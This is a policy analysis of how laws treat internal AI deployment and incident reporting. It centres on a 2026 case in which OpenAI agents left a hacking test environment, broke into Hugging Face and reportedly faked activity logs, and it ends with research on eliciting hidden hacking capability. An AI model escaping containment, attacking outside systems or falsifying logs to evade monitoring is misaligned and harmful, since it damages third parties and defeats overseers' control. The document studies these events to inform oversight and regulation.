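The evidence for these three dangers is uneven. Harm from a model's own actions is no longer only a theory, since early versions of Mythos Preview misbehaved inside Anthropic, and an internal-only OpenAI research model took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. The case that theft and employee misuse are dangers still rests mainly on motive and opportunity. Delaney and colleagues also doubt that internal use makes outside theft easier, since the weights of an internal model are probably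 no easier to steal than those of a public one. That doesn't defeat METR's argument that if someone steals a model before testers have examined it, nobody knows how dangerous the stolen model is.

METR wanted companies to forecast what future models would be able to do and, at a minimum, to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It also asked for better security, better disclosure and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It considers testing before release necessary too. Anthropic's 24-hour review in February 2026 was close to the minimum METR had proposed, except that the company reviewed its own model.

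### Three gaps in the rules on internal use

Kwon and Casper examined how internal use is treated in the EU, California and New York laws and in a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA). Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced AIREA in September 2025, and Congress has not passed it. The three gaps Kwon and Casper found come from an assumption common in product law, that a company first develops something and then sells it.

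One is unclear scope. A model that writes code for its successor is doing useful work and is also part of a research project, so a company can plausibly call its use either. Much can depend on the label under AIREA. The bill requires every developer of a sufficiently advanced system to take part in government evaluations, but its main penalty is a ban on deploying a system that breaks the rules. It defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban doesn't affect a company that never does this. In Europe, developers who sign the Code define their own risk tiers, so a company could describe its internal environment as low-risk and apply lighter protections there.

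An assessment covers a model at one point in time, but internal systems keep changing. Customers want a stable version of a product, while employees can retrain an internal model whenever they like. The invented company's model changed between its January assessment and March. In the Kwon and Casper example on which that case is based, engineers fine-tune the system every day in February, yet the company has nothing to disclose in March if its own criteria treat each change as immaterial. One assessed model can also split into several variants that develop separately.

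Small changes can add up quickly. Suppose a company's criteria count a change as material if it raises performance by 5%, and engineers make 20 changes in February that each add 2%. No single change reaches the threshold, but by March the model performs about 49% better (1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49) than the one the company assessed in January. If the company compared each version with the January model instead of the previous day's, the total gain would pass 5% with the third change.

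The EU's Code comes closest to dealing with this problem. It lists new tools and more computing power at run time as possible reasons to update a Model Report. But a company must update the report only if it has reasonable grounds to believe its earlier safety case no longer holds, and no outsider is watching the changes as they happen.

The remaining gap is that regulators lack information. When a company sells a model, they can learn about it from customers who complain, researchers who study it and competitors who take it apart. They have none of these sources of information for an internal model. Under AIREA the Department of Energy could demand code, training data and even model weights, but officials would first have to know that a company was covered. That depends on facts such as how much computing power the company used and what its system can do, which officials can't demand until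 they know the company is covered. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a highly capable internal system for years, in violation of the bill, without anyone noticing.

This circular problem may be less serious in practice than in theory, at least for now. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, and officials could name most of them without any legal powers. But officials can't easily find out which systems those companies are running this month or what they use them for, and New York's registration rule won't provide that information.

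Kwon and Casper contrast this with two industries where the regulator is involved before there is a product to sell. In nuclear power, government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and in medicine, companies submit trial plans before they test a drug on people.

### Whether the EU's AI Act covers unreleased models

The European dispute depends on the difference between a model and a system. A model is the trained network, while a system also includes the software, tools and permissions needed to do a job. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to companies "putting into service" an AI system in the Union, and Article 3(11) defines that to include supply for a company's own use. For general-purpose models, however, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only "placing on the market". On a narrow reading, a company can therefore run such a model in-house without taking on any of the duties for general-purpose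 models.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the narrow reading fails because of Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction. Under that recital, a company's model counts as placed on the market when the company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Useful internal models almost always need this kind of integration, because a model can't run experiments without access to code and computers. Pistillo adds that, under the narrow reading, the Act would oddly cover in-house systems built on weaker, specialized models but exempt those built on the most capable ones.

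The same recital also helps the other side, because it exempts a company's own model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company whose AI writes much of the code for its next product would struggle to call that work inessential, though one that used a model only for accounting might succeed. Pistillo rejects an argument based on Recital 109 because a recital can't override the Act's articles, and an opponent could likewise answer that Recital 97 can't add words that Article 2(1)(a) leaves out. The EU's Court of Justice does allow recitals to clarify what an article means, so this point alone doesn't settle the dispute.

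Companies that use a model for AI research have other provisions to cite:

- Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and used for the sole purpose of scientific research and development.
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service.
- Article 3(63) leaves out of the definition of a general-purpose model those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

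Pistillo reads these exemptions narrowly. The phrase "sole purpose" rules out a model that also helps build products, and Recital 25 separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which the Act covers once a system is in service. Pistillo suggests where the line might fall by analogy with EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as controlled work with less than a tonne of a substance a year. Under that law, scaling up production in a pilot plant counts as product research. Training next year's commercial model looks more like the pilot-plant work. Apollo Research's summary, *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), acknowledges that the Commission could take a broader view and treat AI research on the scale of CERN's particle collider as scientific.

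Whether the Act applies also depends on where the system and its output are used. If engineers in San Francisco use a system on servers in California and none of its output reaches Europe, the Act largely doesn't apply. If engineers in Dublin use it, Article 2(1)(b) could apply, because it covers deployers located in the Union. If the Dublin office only receives the system's output, Article 2(1)(c) might be enough to bring the system under the Act. Both provisions concern systems, so applying the Act to the underlying model still requires the argument from Recital 97.

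The dispute matters most for models that a company never releases. Once the Act covers a model, the provider must manage its risks over its whole lifecycle, including development before release. Under Pistillo's reading, the duties for a model with Mythos Preview's dates would apply from 24 February instead of 7 April, if someone used the system in the Union. Apollo Research called the question open in December 2025. It was still open after the Hugging Face intrusion, when Andrš (2026) warned companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* not to assume that in-house models are exempt.

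### The case against early outside testing

Security is the most serious objection to outside testing. Each added tester could leak information and has an account that a thief could attack. METR itself concedes that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret provides some protection. In the case of the cryptographic discoveries, publishing the methods early would have helped attackers before anyone could switch to safer standards.

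But companies can keep information from the public and still share it with selected outsiders. Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about the weaknesses while withholding the details from everyone else, and government testers had access to Mythos Preview. Kwon and Casper note that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already handle trade secrets, although doing the same for AI would take secure facilities and expert staff. A small state office without either would be a poor place to store a frontier model's weights, but testers could avoid that problem by working on the company's own machines.

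Testing also takes time. If outsiders had needed 20 working days with Mythos Preview before employees could use it, and had started on 24 February, internal use would have begun in late March, delaying the company's research by four weeks. A competitor without the same rule would not face that delay. Kwon and Casper also worry that a broad definition of internal deployment could discourage harmless experiments. One answer is to require a short check before wide internal use and let longer tests continue during that use. Anthropic's review took only a day, which was probably too short, since the company later reported finding problems in its safety processes after using the model internally.

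Developers can also object to testing an unfinished model because it changes from week to week, may not yet have its safety training, and might produce an alarming result that applies only to a version customers will never see. This is a fair objection to publishing such results as a verdict on the final product, but a weaker reason not to test, because employees work with the unfinished version and give it access to the company's systems. METR's proposal would also require testing only the version about to go into widespread internal use, not every snapshot.

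## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and the reporting law that did not apply

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, when the models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's computers. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the attack, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. (An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools.) No American AI law then in force appears to have required OpenAI to report the incident. The company published a detailed account anyway, so the public has dates for stages of the lag that companies normally keep private.

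### From the first signs to the lawsuit

The earliest signs appeared in training runs. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the first attempt came on 8 May, when an agent failed to reach the internet from a run that was supposed to have no access. By 26 May other agents had succeeded. Around the same time an internal team noticed the forbidden access and an agent exchanging messages with others. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts both episodes as missed warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

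A second alert on 5 July led OpenAI to take the affected software offline and tighten access to it. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the response did not know about the agents' messages or understand their significance. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but the company did not yet know which model the system used.

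| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since previous event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 May | Agents have reached the internet; a team notices at about this time | |
| 27 June | First monitoring alert; the test continues | 32 |
| 5 July | Second alert; OpenAI takes software offline | 8 |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | 2 |
| 11 July | Attack on Hugging Face begins | 4 |
| 13 July | Attack ends | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 3 |
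| 19 July | New alert inside OpenAI | 3 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | 1 |
| 21 July | OpenAI's public statement | 1 |
| 10 August | State official says the reporting threshold was not met | 20 |
| 26 August | OpenAI's technical report | 16 |
| 16 November | California sues | 82 |

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation by 9 September, at most 50 days after OpenAI's statement and at least 68 days before the lawsuit. Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena earlier, in the last week of August.

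The whole sequence takes 174 days. OpenAI's public statement came 56 days after 26 May, and 46 of those days had passed before the attack began. The public learned of the attack within five days of its start and learned who was responsible within ten, which is quick by the standards of corporate security.

Of the five moments of the lag, t₀ falls on 26 May at the latest, because the agents had left the test environment by then and so were plainly able to. The team's observation could count as t₁, although nobody seems to have treated it as a finding at the time. OpenAI took partial measures on 5 July and began containing the agents properly on 20 July (t₄), 55 days after 26 May. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. But t₂ and t₃ have no dates, because nobody decided that the events met a legal definition and so no legally required report followed. The legal lag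 therefore has no end point, and the 55 days measure only how long OpenAI took to act voluntarily.

The May dates come only from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, investigated the agents' behaviour independently, but their review covered only 26 June to 13 July. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated or fixed the problem.

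### Who discovered the attack

OpenAI and the state give different accounts of how the company found out. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

The technical report gives a fuller sequence, which partly supports both. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer and asked whether the breach had exposed OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about activity on its own systems, which staff had no reason to connect with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and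 its own investigation had found traces of an OpenAI system.

OpenAI's team found misbehaving agents on its own, but it needed Hugging Face's information to establish what they had done to Hugging Face. The 19 July alert was also partly luck, because the agents triggered it by what they did inside OpenAI after the attack was over. If they had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its part in the attack much later, perhaps only when Hugging Face's investigators traced it.

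The disagreement would matter under a law whose deadline runs from "discovering" an incident. Choosing between 19 and 20 July changes the due date by one day, while choosing late May makes it almost eight weeks earlier. The late May date depends on whose knowledge counts, since one team had seen something that the leaders responsible for security incidents had not, and SB 53 has no rule for deciding this.

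### The definition of a critical safety incident

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and an event has to fit only one of them:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
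- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in certain circumstances.

No account of the attack involves stolen or altered weights, and nobody was physically injured, so the provision on weights does not apply. The provision on loss of control also requires a physical injury, so it does not apply either, even though OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents.

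SB 53's catastrophic-risk provision comes closer to covering the July attack. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. The attack involved both. But the Act also sets a threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Hugging Face lost control of some internal data and credentials and had to rebuild servers, which is far below that threshold.

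The remaining provision, on deception, is the only one that requires no harm. Within days of OpenAI's statement, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of LawAI analyzed this provision in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). They explain that a report is due only if the event meets three conditions. The model must use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, it must do so "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and the manner must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

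They thought deception was arguable, because in July nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence has since become stronger. According to Mission Local, METR's report found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The report appeared on 26 August, 16 days after Snow gave the state's answer.

Readers of the Act disagree about the evaluation condition. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes it to exclude the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, since OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking skill on set tasks, not deception of OpenAI. Their reading fits the wording better because "this behavior" refers to the deceptive techniques. It also avoids the odd result of exempting almost anything a model does during a test.

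Arnold and Llerena consider the risk condition the hardest to meet. The financial harm was limited and nobody was injured, which is far short of 50 deaths. There is still a case that the condition was met, because hundreds of agents had worked together to take over parts of a well-defended company. OpenAI itself calls the episode a "warning shot" for the world, so it would find it awkward to argue that the event demonstrated no material increase in risk.

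The state's conclusion is therefore defensible, but the law's text also allows a different one. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This concern is reasonable, because a small office could miss a serious report among hundreds of trivial ones. Still, Arnold and Llerena point out that the deception provision is circular. Officials often can't know whether a model deceived anyone, or how much risk an event reveals, until they have the detailed information that a report is meant to supply.

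### Late reports and missing reports

A reporting law can fail because its deadline is too long or because it doesn't require a report at all. Shortening California's deadline from 15 days to New York's 72 hours would not fix the second problem. New York and Illinois have shorter deadlines but use the same definition as California, so their laws would not have required a report either, had they been in force.

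Suppose instead that the law had covered these events. The due date would then depend on which event started the clock:

| Clock starts | Due within 72 hours | Due within 15 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 May, agents have reached the internet | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June, first alert | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July, second alert | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July, link to Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

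The choice between a 72-hour and a 15-day deadline would hardly have mattered if the law covered only the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI went public on 21 July, before either deadline. If the law also covered unauthorized internet access, a report due within 72 hours of the June alert would have reached the state 11 days before the attack, while one due within 15 days could have arrived on the attack's second day. A shorter deadline is therefore valuable only once legislators have widened the definition to include near misses.

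Even a report on 30 June would have helped only if someone acted on it. The staff who saw the June alert thought the test could continue, and an official reading their summary might well have agreed. Another team had seen something similar, so OpenAI would have had more reason to look again if the report had required the June responders to check with other teams.

Arnold and Llerena would widen the definition but relax most of the deadlines. They want reports of events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in fields such as hacking, or that expose failures of safety and security. For many such events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, they suggest a simple notice first and the details later, so that companies can concentrate on fixing the problem. That makes sense for the attack itself, which was over before OpenAI knew about it. It fits the June alert less well,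 because under a slow timeline the report would have come after the only period in which a warning could have prevented anything. A brief early notice would probably provide that warning and still let the company concentrate on the fix.

Even when the law covers an incident, the resulting report may not contain much, because California requires so little detail. OpenAI published its technical report 36 days after its first statement, revealing what the internal team had seen three months earlier, in late May. A 4 August report written to satisfy SB 53 could have left that out.

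The EU's Code of Practice might have come closer to covering the attack, because its category of serious cybersecurity breaches doesn't require an injury. OpenAI learned of its models' involvement on 20 July, so the five-day deadline for reporting such a breach would have been 25 July. Whether the EU rules cover the research model depends on the unresolved dispute about internal use, but GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product, so OpenAI would have had a weaker argument that this model's part in the attack was exempt.

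### Why California sued under older laws

If no report was due, OpenAI broke no law by not filing one. The California Attorney General therefore sued under two much older and broader statutes. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, the state's unfair competition law, bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officers act to end a public nuisance, which is something that interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community. Neither statute depends on training compute, the number of injuries or whether the incident happened during a test.

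The complaint's unfair competition claim is that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it failed to follow its own policies and missed signs that agents had got out. On this theory, the wrong is the difference between what OpenAI promised and what it did, so the state doesn't need to prove that anyone was hurt.

The nuisance claim concerns possible future harm. California argues in its complaint that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who relies on a connected computer, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". A nuisance claim suits that argument because a court can order a defendant to remove a continuing danger, whereas SB 53 mainly provides for fines. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and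 give up profits from the ones he calls risky.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. He is largely right that other laboratories have identified the problem, but that doesn't answer the claim about misleading statements, which depends on what OpenAI itself said. The court has not yet ruled.

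The lawsuit is a slow substitute for a reporting rule. It came 128 days after the attack began, and a judge would have to decide after the event what care a developer should have taken. It does give the state a way to demand evidence, although according to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

The dispute over SB 53 extends beyond its reporting rule. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI may have broken a different duty under the law by releasing new models without publishing the risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). That duty applies only when a developer releases a model, so it would not have covered the research model in July.

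### Attempts to widen the law

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the stronger bill the governor vetoed in 2024. In July he told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong, though the work wasn't finished. By September he was more critical of how the state had arrived at SB 53, telling Mission Local that opponents had dismissed his warnings as science fiction and "it turns out we were right". He believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

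He may be right. The final text of SB 1047 required reporting of a model's unrequested autonomous behaviour, even without any injury, if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. But that condition resembles the one in SB 53 that Arnold and Llerena found hardest to satisfy, so a cautious official could have reached the same conclusion in August. SB 1047's annual outside audits might have made more difference, since an auditor could have asked in June why agents were sending each other messages. Governor Newsom's office responded to the criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated".

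OpenAI asked for such an update on 21 August, a month after its statement. It had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. Under the proposal, as described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), SB 53 would apply to frontier models while they are still in training or evaluation, and developers would have to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined those incidents as conduct that could bypass an outside party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development to stop models from bypassing a company's internal controls.

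The July attack easily fits OpenAI's definition. The signs in May and June fit less well, because agents that reach the internet or interfere with their own developer's software haven't necessarily threatened anyone else's data. Agents did use Hugging Face accounts without authorization in May, though OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. Much would depend on how officials read the word "could", and a developer reading the definition strictly might still have waited until 11 July to conclude that it had something to report.

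Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, welcomed OpenAI's request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. Others saw self-interest, since a company gains publicity by describing its unreleased models as frighteningly capable. On 3 August, 18 days before OpenAI made its request, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks.

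The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and Politico reported that OpenAI might not get the changes through. It is unclear whether legislators adopted any of them. Even if they did, an amendment would probably not create a duty to report an attack that had already happened.

### Delays in other 2026 cases

Other companies disclosed similar incidents soon after OpenAI's statement. Anthropic disclosed four cases between 30 July and 9 September, beginning nine days after OpenAI's statement, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It reviewed the cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Meta also disclosed an intrusion. The timing suggests that OpenAI's statement prompted other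 companies to search their records, or made it easier for them to admit what they had already found.

Some intrusions took far longer to become public. According to Mission Local, agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website in May, and the public learned of it more than three months later, from a Reuters report in September. In Australia, the public learned on 24 September that a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, had been accessed on 18 June, 98 days earlier.

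The ten days between the start of the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's statement look unusually short against those figures, probably because Hugging Face had the skill to detect the attack and was willing to announce it. OpenAI then had to choose between identifying itself and waiting for investigators to do it. It would not have faced that pressure if the victim had noticed nothing, so disclosure probably usually takes longer than it did in this case, which is the best documented.

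This case shows that a serious attack by an AI system can fall outside a reporting law written with such attacks in mind, and that a company can have evidence of a problem for weeks without the people in charge of security recognizing it. A single case can't show how often either happens. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give details on all the incidents it knows about. That number may include both minor and serious escapes, and OpenAI might count them differently. If the court orders OpenAI to produce records of every incident, the dates could provide the first real estimate of how long these delays usually last.

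## Experiments on abilities that earlier tests missed

A company can test a model honestly and still miss a dangerous capability. In the invented case above, the January assessment put the model below the company's threshold, but in April a team with better tools watched it break into test systems. Further training may explain some of that change, but a model can also do more with the same weights if someone finds a better way to use it. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test found and what the same model can do with better elicitation. A wide gap lengthens the interval between a new capability (t₀) and a positive test (t₁), and no law limits that interval.

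### Getting more out of a trained model

The simplest change is a better prompt, such as one that tells the model to reason step by step or shows it a few solved examples. Tools such as a calculator or a web browser let the model compute or look up answers it would otherwise guess. Scaffolding is software around the model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or copies of itself to work with. Fine-tuning is light further training that adjusts the model's weights using a small fraction of the original computing power, often to teach it to use a tool or to stop it refusing requests. A user can also let the model work longer on each task, or run many copies at once.

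Running more copies of a model can help an attacker even if the copies never communicate. Suppose a model succeeds at a particular break-in 1% of the time. A tester who tries five times has a 95% chance of seeing only failures (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95), and would then probably report that the model can't do it. An attacker needs only one success, and running 300 copies gives a 95% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). These figures hold only if the attempts are independent. Copies of the same model often fail in the same way, so the real benefit is usually smaller.

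If a system lacks an ability only because nobody has written the software it needs, it gains the ability when someone writes that software, which may be months after the last required test.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Improvements on different tests are hard to compare, since ten points on a mathematics exam may be worth more or less than ten points on a general-knowledge quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). They start with a model trained with compute C, add an enhancement and note the new score. They then estimate C′, the training compute a developer would have needed to reach that score without the enhancement:

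CEG = C′ / C

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" uses only published results to estimate the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of a technique, which is how many times more training compute would be needed to improve performance by the same amount. For example, Toolformer was a small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outscored GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the CEG on those questions was more than 20.

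| Enhancement | Estimated CEG | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt to think step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on some benchmarks | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Scaffolding (an agent called LATS) | More than 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | 1 |
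| Choosing the best of 100 attempts | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. The developer then fine-tunes the model to use a set of hacking tools. If the CEG is 5, the model performs that task like one trained with 5 × 2 × 10^24 = 10^25 operations. If the fine-tuning took 1% of the original compute, the total is 2.02 × 10^24, still below the threshold. *The Inference Gap*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes how a developer could similarly keep the training run below the threshold and make up the difference with computing power at run time.

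A gain on one task may not carry over to another, so a model with a fivefold gain at hacking may be no better at biology. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT, an early method of training models on human feedback, gave a more than 3,900-fold gain in following instructions but none on many language benchmarks. They have little confidence in any single estimate, partly because other differences between the models confounded some of the comparisons. Developers now build several of these techniques into every model they release, so a tester who adds "think step by step" to a 2026 model's prompt shouldn't expect another ninefold gain.

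### Experiments with scaffolding

An early study, METR (2024), suggested that outsiders can improve a model only slightly once its developer has done its own work on it. METR ran several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including server repairs, research questions and a few easy hacking challenges. With the same basic scaffold, the raw model succeeded 5% of the time and the version OpenAI issued in June 2023 succeeded 30% of the time. That improvement was about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so testing only the raw model would have missed roughly a generation of progress. METR then improved the prompts, added tools and trained a second model to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the score only to 38%, and the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

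METR tentatively concluded that making a competently fine-tuned model much more capable is not easy, though it still expected that there was substantial room for improvement. It could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, without direct access to the weights, and its tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a more recent and independent study, found larger effects. Starace registered predictions in advance, then compared three scaffolds on five models, using 139 questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold let the model alternate between thinking and acting, another had it write a complete plan before starting, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points, but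 that of GPT-5.5 by only 6.

The 28-point difference excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault. If those count as failures, the difference falls to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different web browsing tool from the other two, which may account for part of the effect. Still, the data did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. On the harder questions, Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than either of the weaker Anthropic models did. If that holds more generally, testers can't assume that the elicitation gap will close by itself as models improve.

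### Experiments with computing time

The best measurements of the gap in 2026 come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) than usual. The models could submit multiple answers, and in half of the runs they received feedback on whether each answer was right. A model got credit if any of its answers was correct.

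| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
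| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The medical benchmark is the clearest case in which more computing time doesn't help, since a budget 625 times larger added almost nothing. The two software benchmarks, by contrast, showed small gains because testers already give models large budgets there. AISI's summary, *More compute, more capability*, reports that a tenfold increase from 1 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. So the gap on a benchmark can be tiny or large, depending on the budget in the original test. The mathematics figure is uncertain because the sample had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

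On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when they were told whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they weren't. Real exams don't provide that feedback, but hacking does, because a hacker can see whether an exploit worked.

Hacking also appears to have the widest gap. AISI expresses the ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the strongest models, AISI estimates a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. About 8% of the tasks needed at least 10 million tokens before any model solved them. In a separate exercise, no model with fewer than 30 million tokens completed an attack on a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours.

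AISI said in May that the longest task in this suite takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation. But the direction is well supported. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they tested on short hacking challenges were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit. In March, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reported that, across seven models, each tenfold increase in computing time added about the same amount of performance, with no plateau.

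METR's 2024 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, while those ten models were still improving at 100 times that budget. The tasks differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but AISI also finds that newer models gain more from extra computing time than older ones do. Testing a 2026 model with a budget that was more than enough for GPT-4 can therefore miss much of what it can do. In MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI, models rebuild existing programs from scratch. According to AISI, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on this test to make progress that earlier models couldn't, on work that would take an engineer weeks.

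### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time, even when the fluid's initial motion and the outside force on it are both smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked in parallel, exchanged 2.7 million messages and reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

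No ordinary test comes near the scale of the Navier–Stokes work, in which the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI used 300 billion tokens on all the problems it tried that week, which the programmer Simon Willison calculated would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model at the time. At that price, the Navier–Stokes work would have cost about $6.5 million. This is consistent with Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), which reports that executives mentioned "millions of dollars" to reporters. Spending that much on each of the 71 tasks in AISI's suite of short hacking challenges would take more than $460 million.

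To separate the new model's contribution from that of scale, OpenAI would have had to run 10,000 copies of GPT-6 Astra and, separately, a single copy of the new model on the same problem. It has not reported either test. The closest comparison is a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. If every agent ran the whole time, this took about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with at most 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. A major result at less than 1% of the scale suggests that the new model accounts for a large part of the success. OpenAI also calls the model significantly more capable than Astra, and noticed the improvement on its benchmarks before it launched the agents.

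The Euler result also helped with the larger Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's researchers gave the solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, moved agents over from other problems and shared each group's best ideas with the others. Partway through, they also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model. Human direction, scale and training all changed during the same 88 hours, so nobody can tell from the published account how much each contributed.

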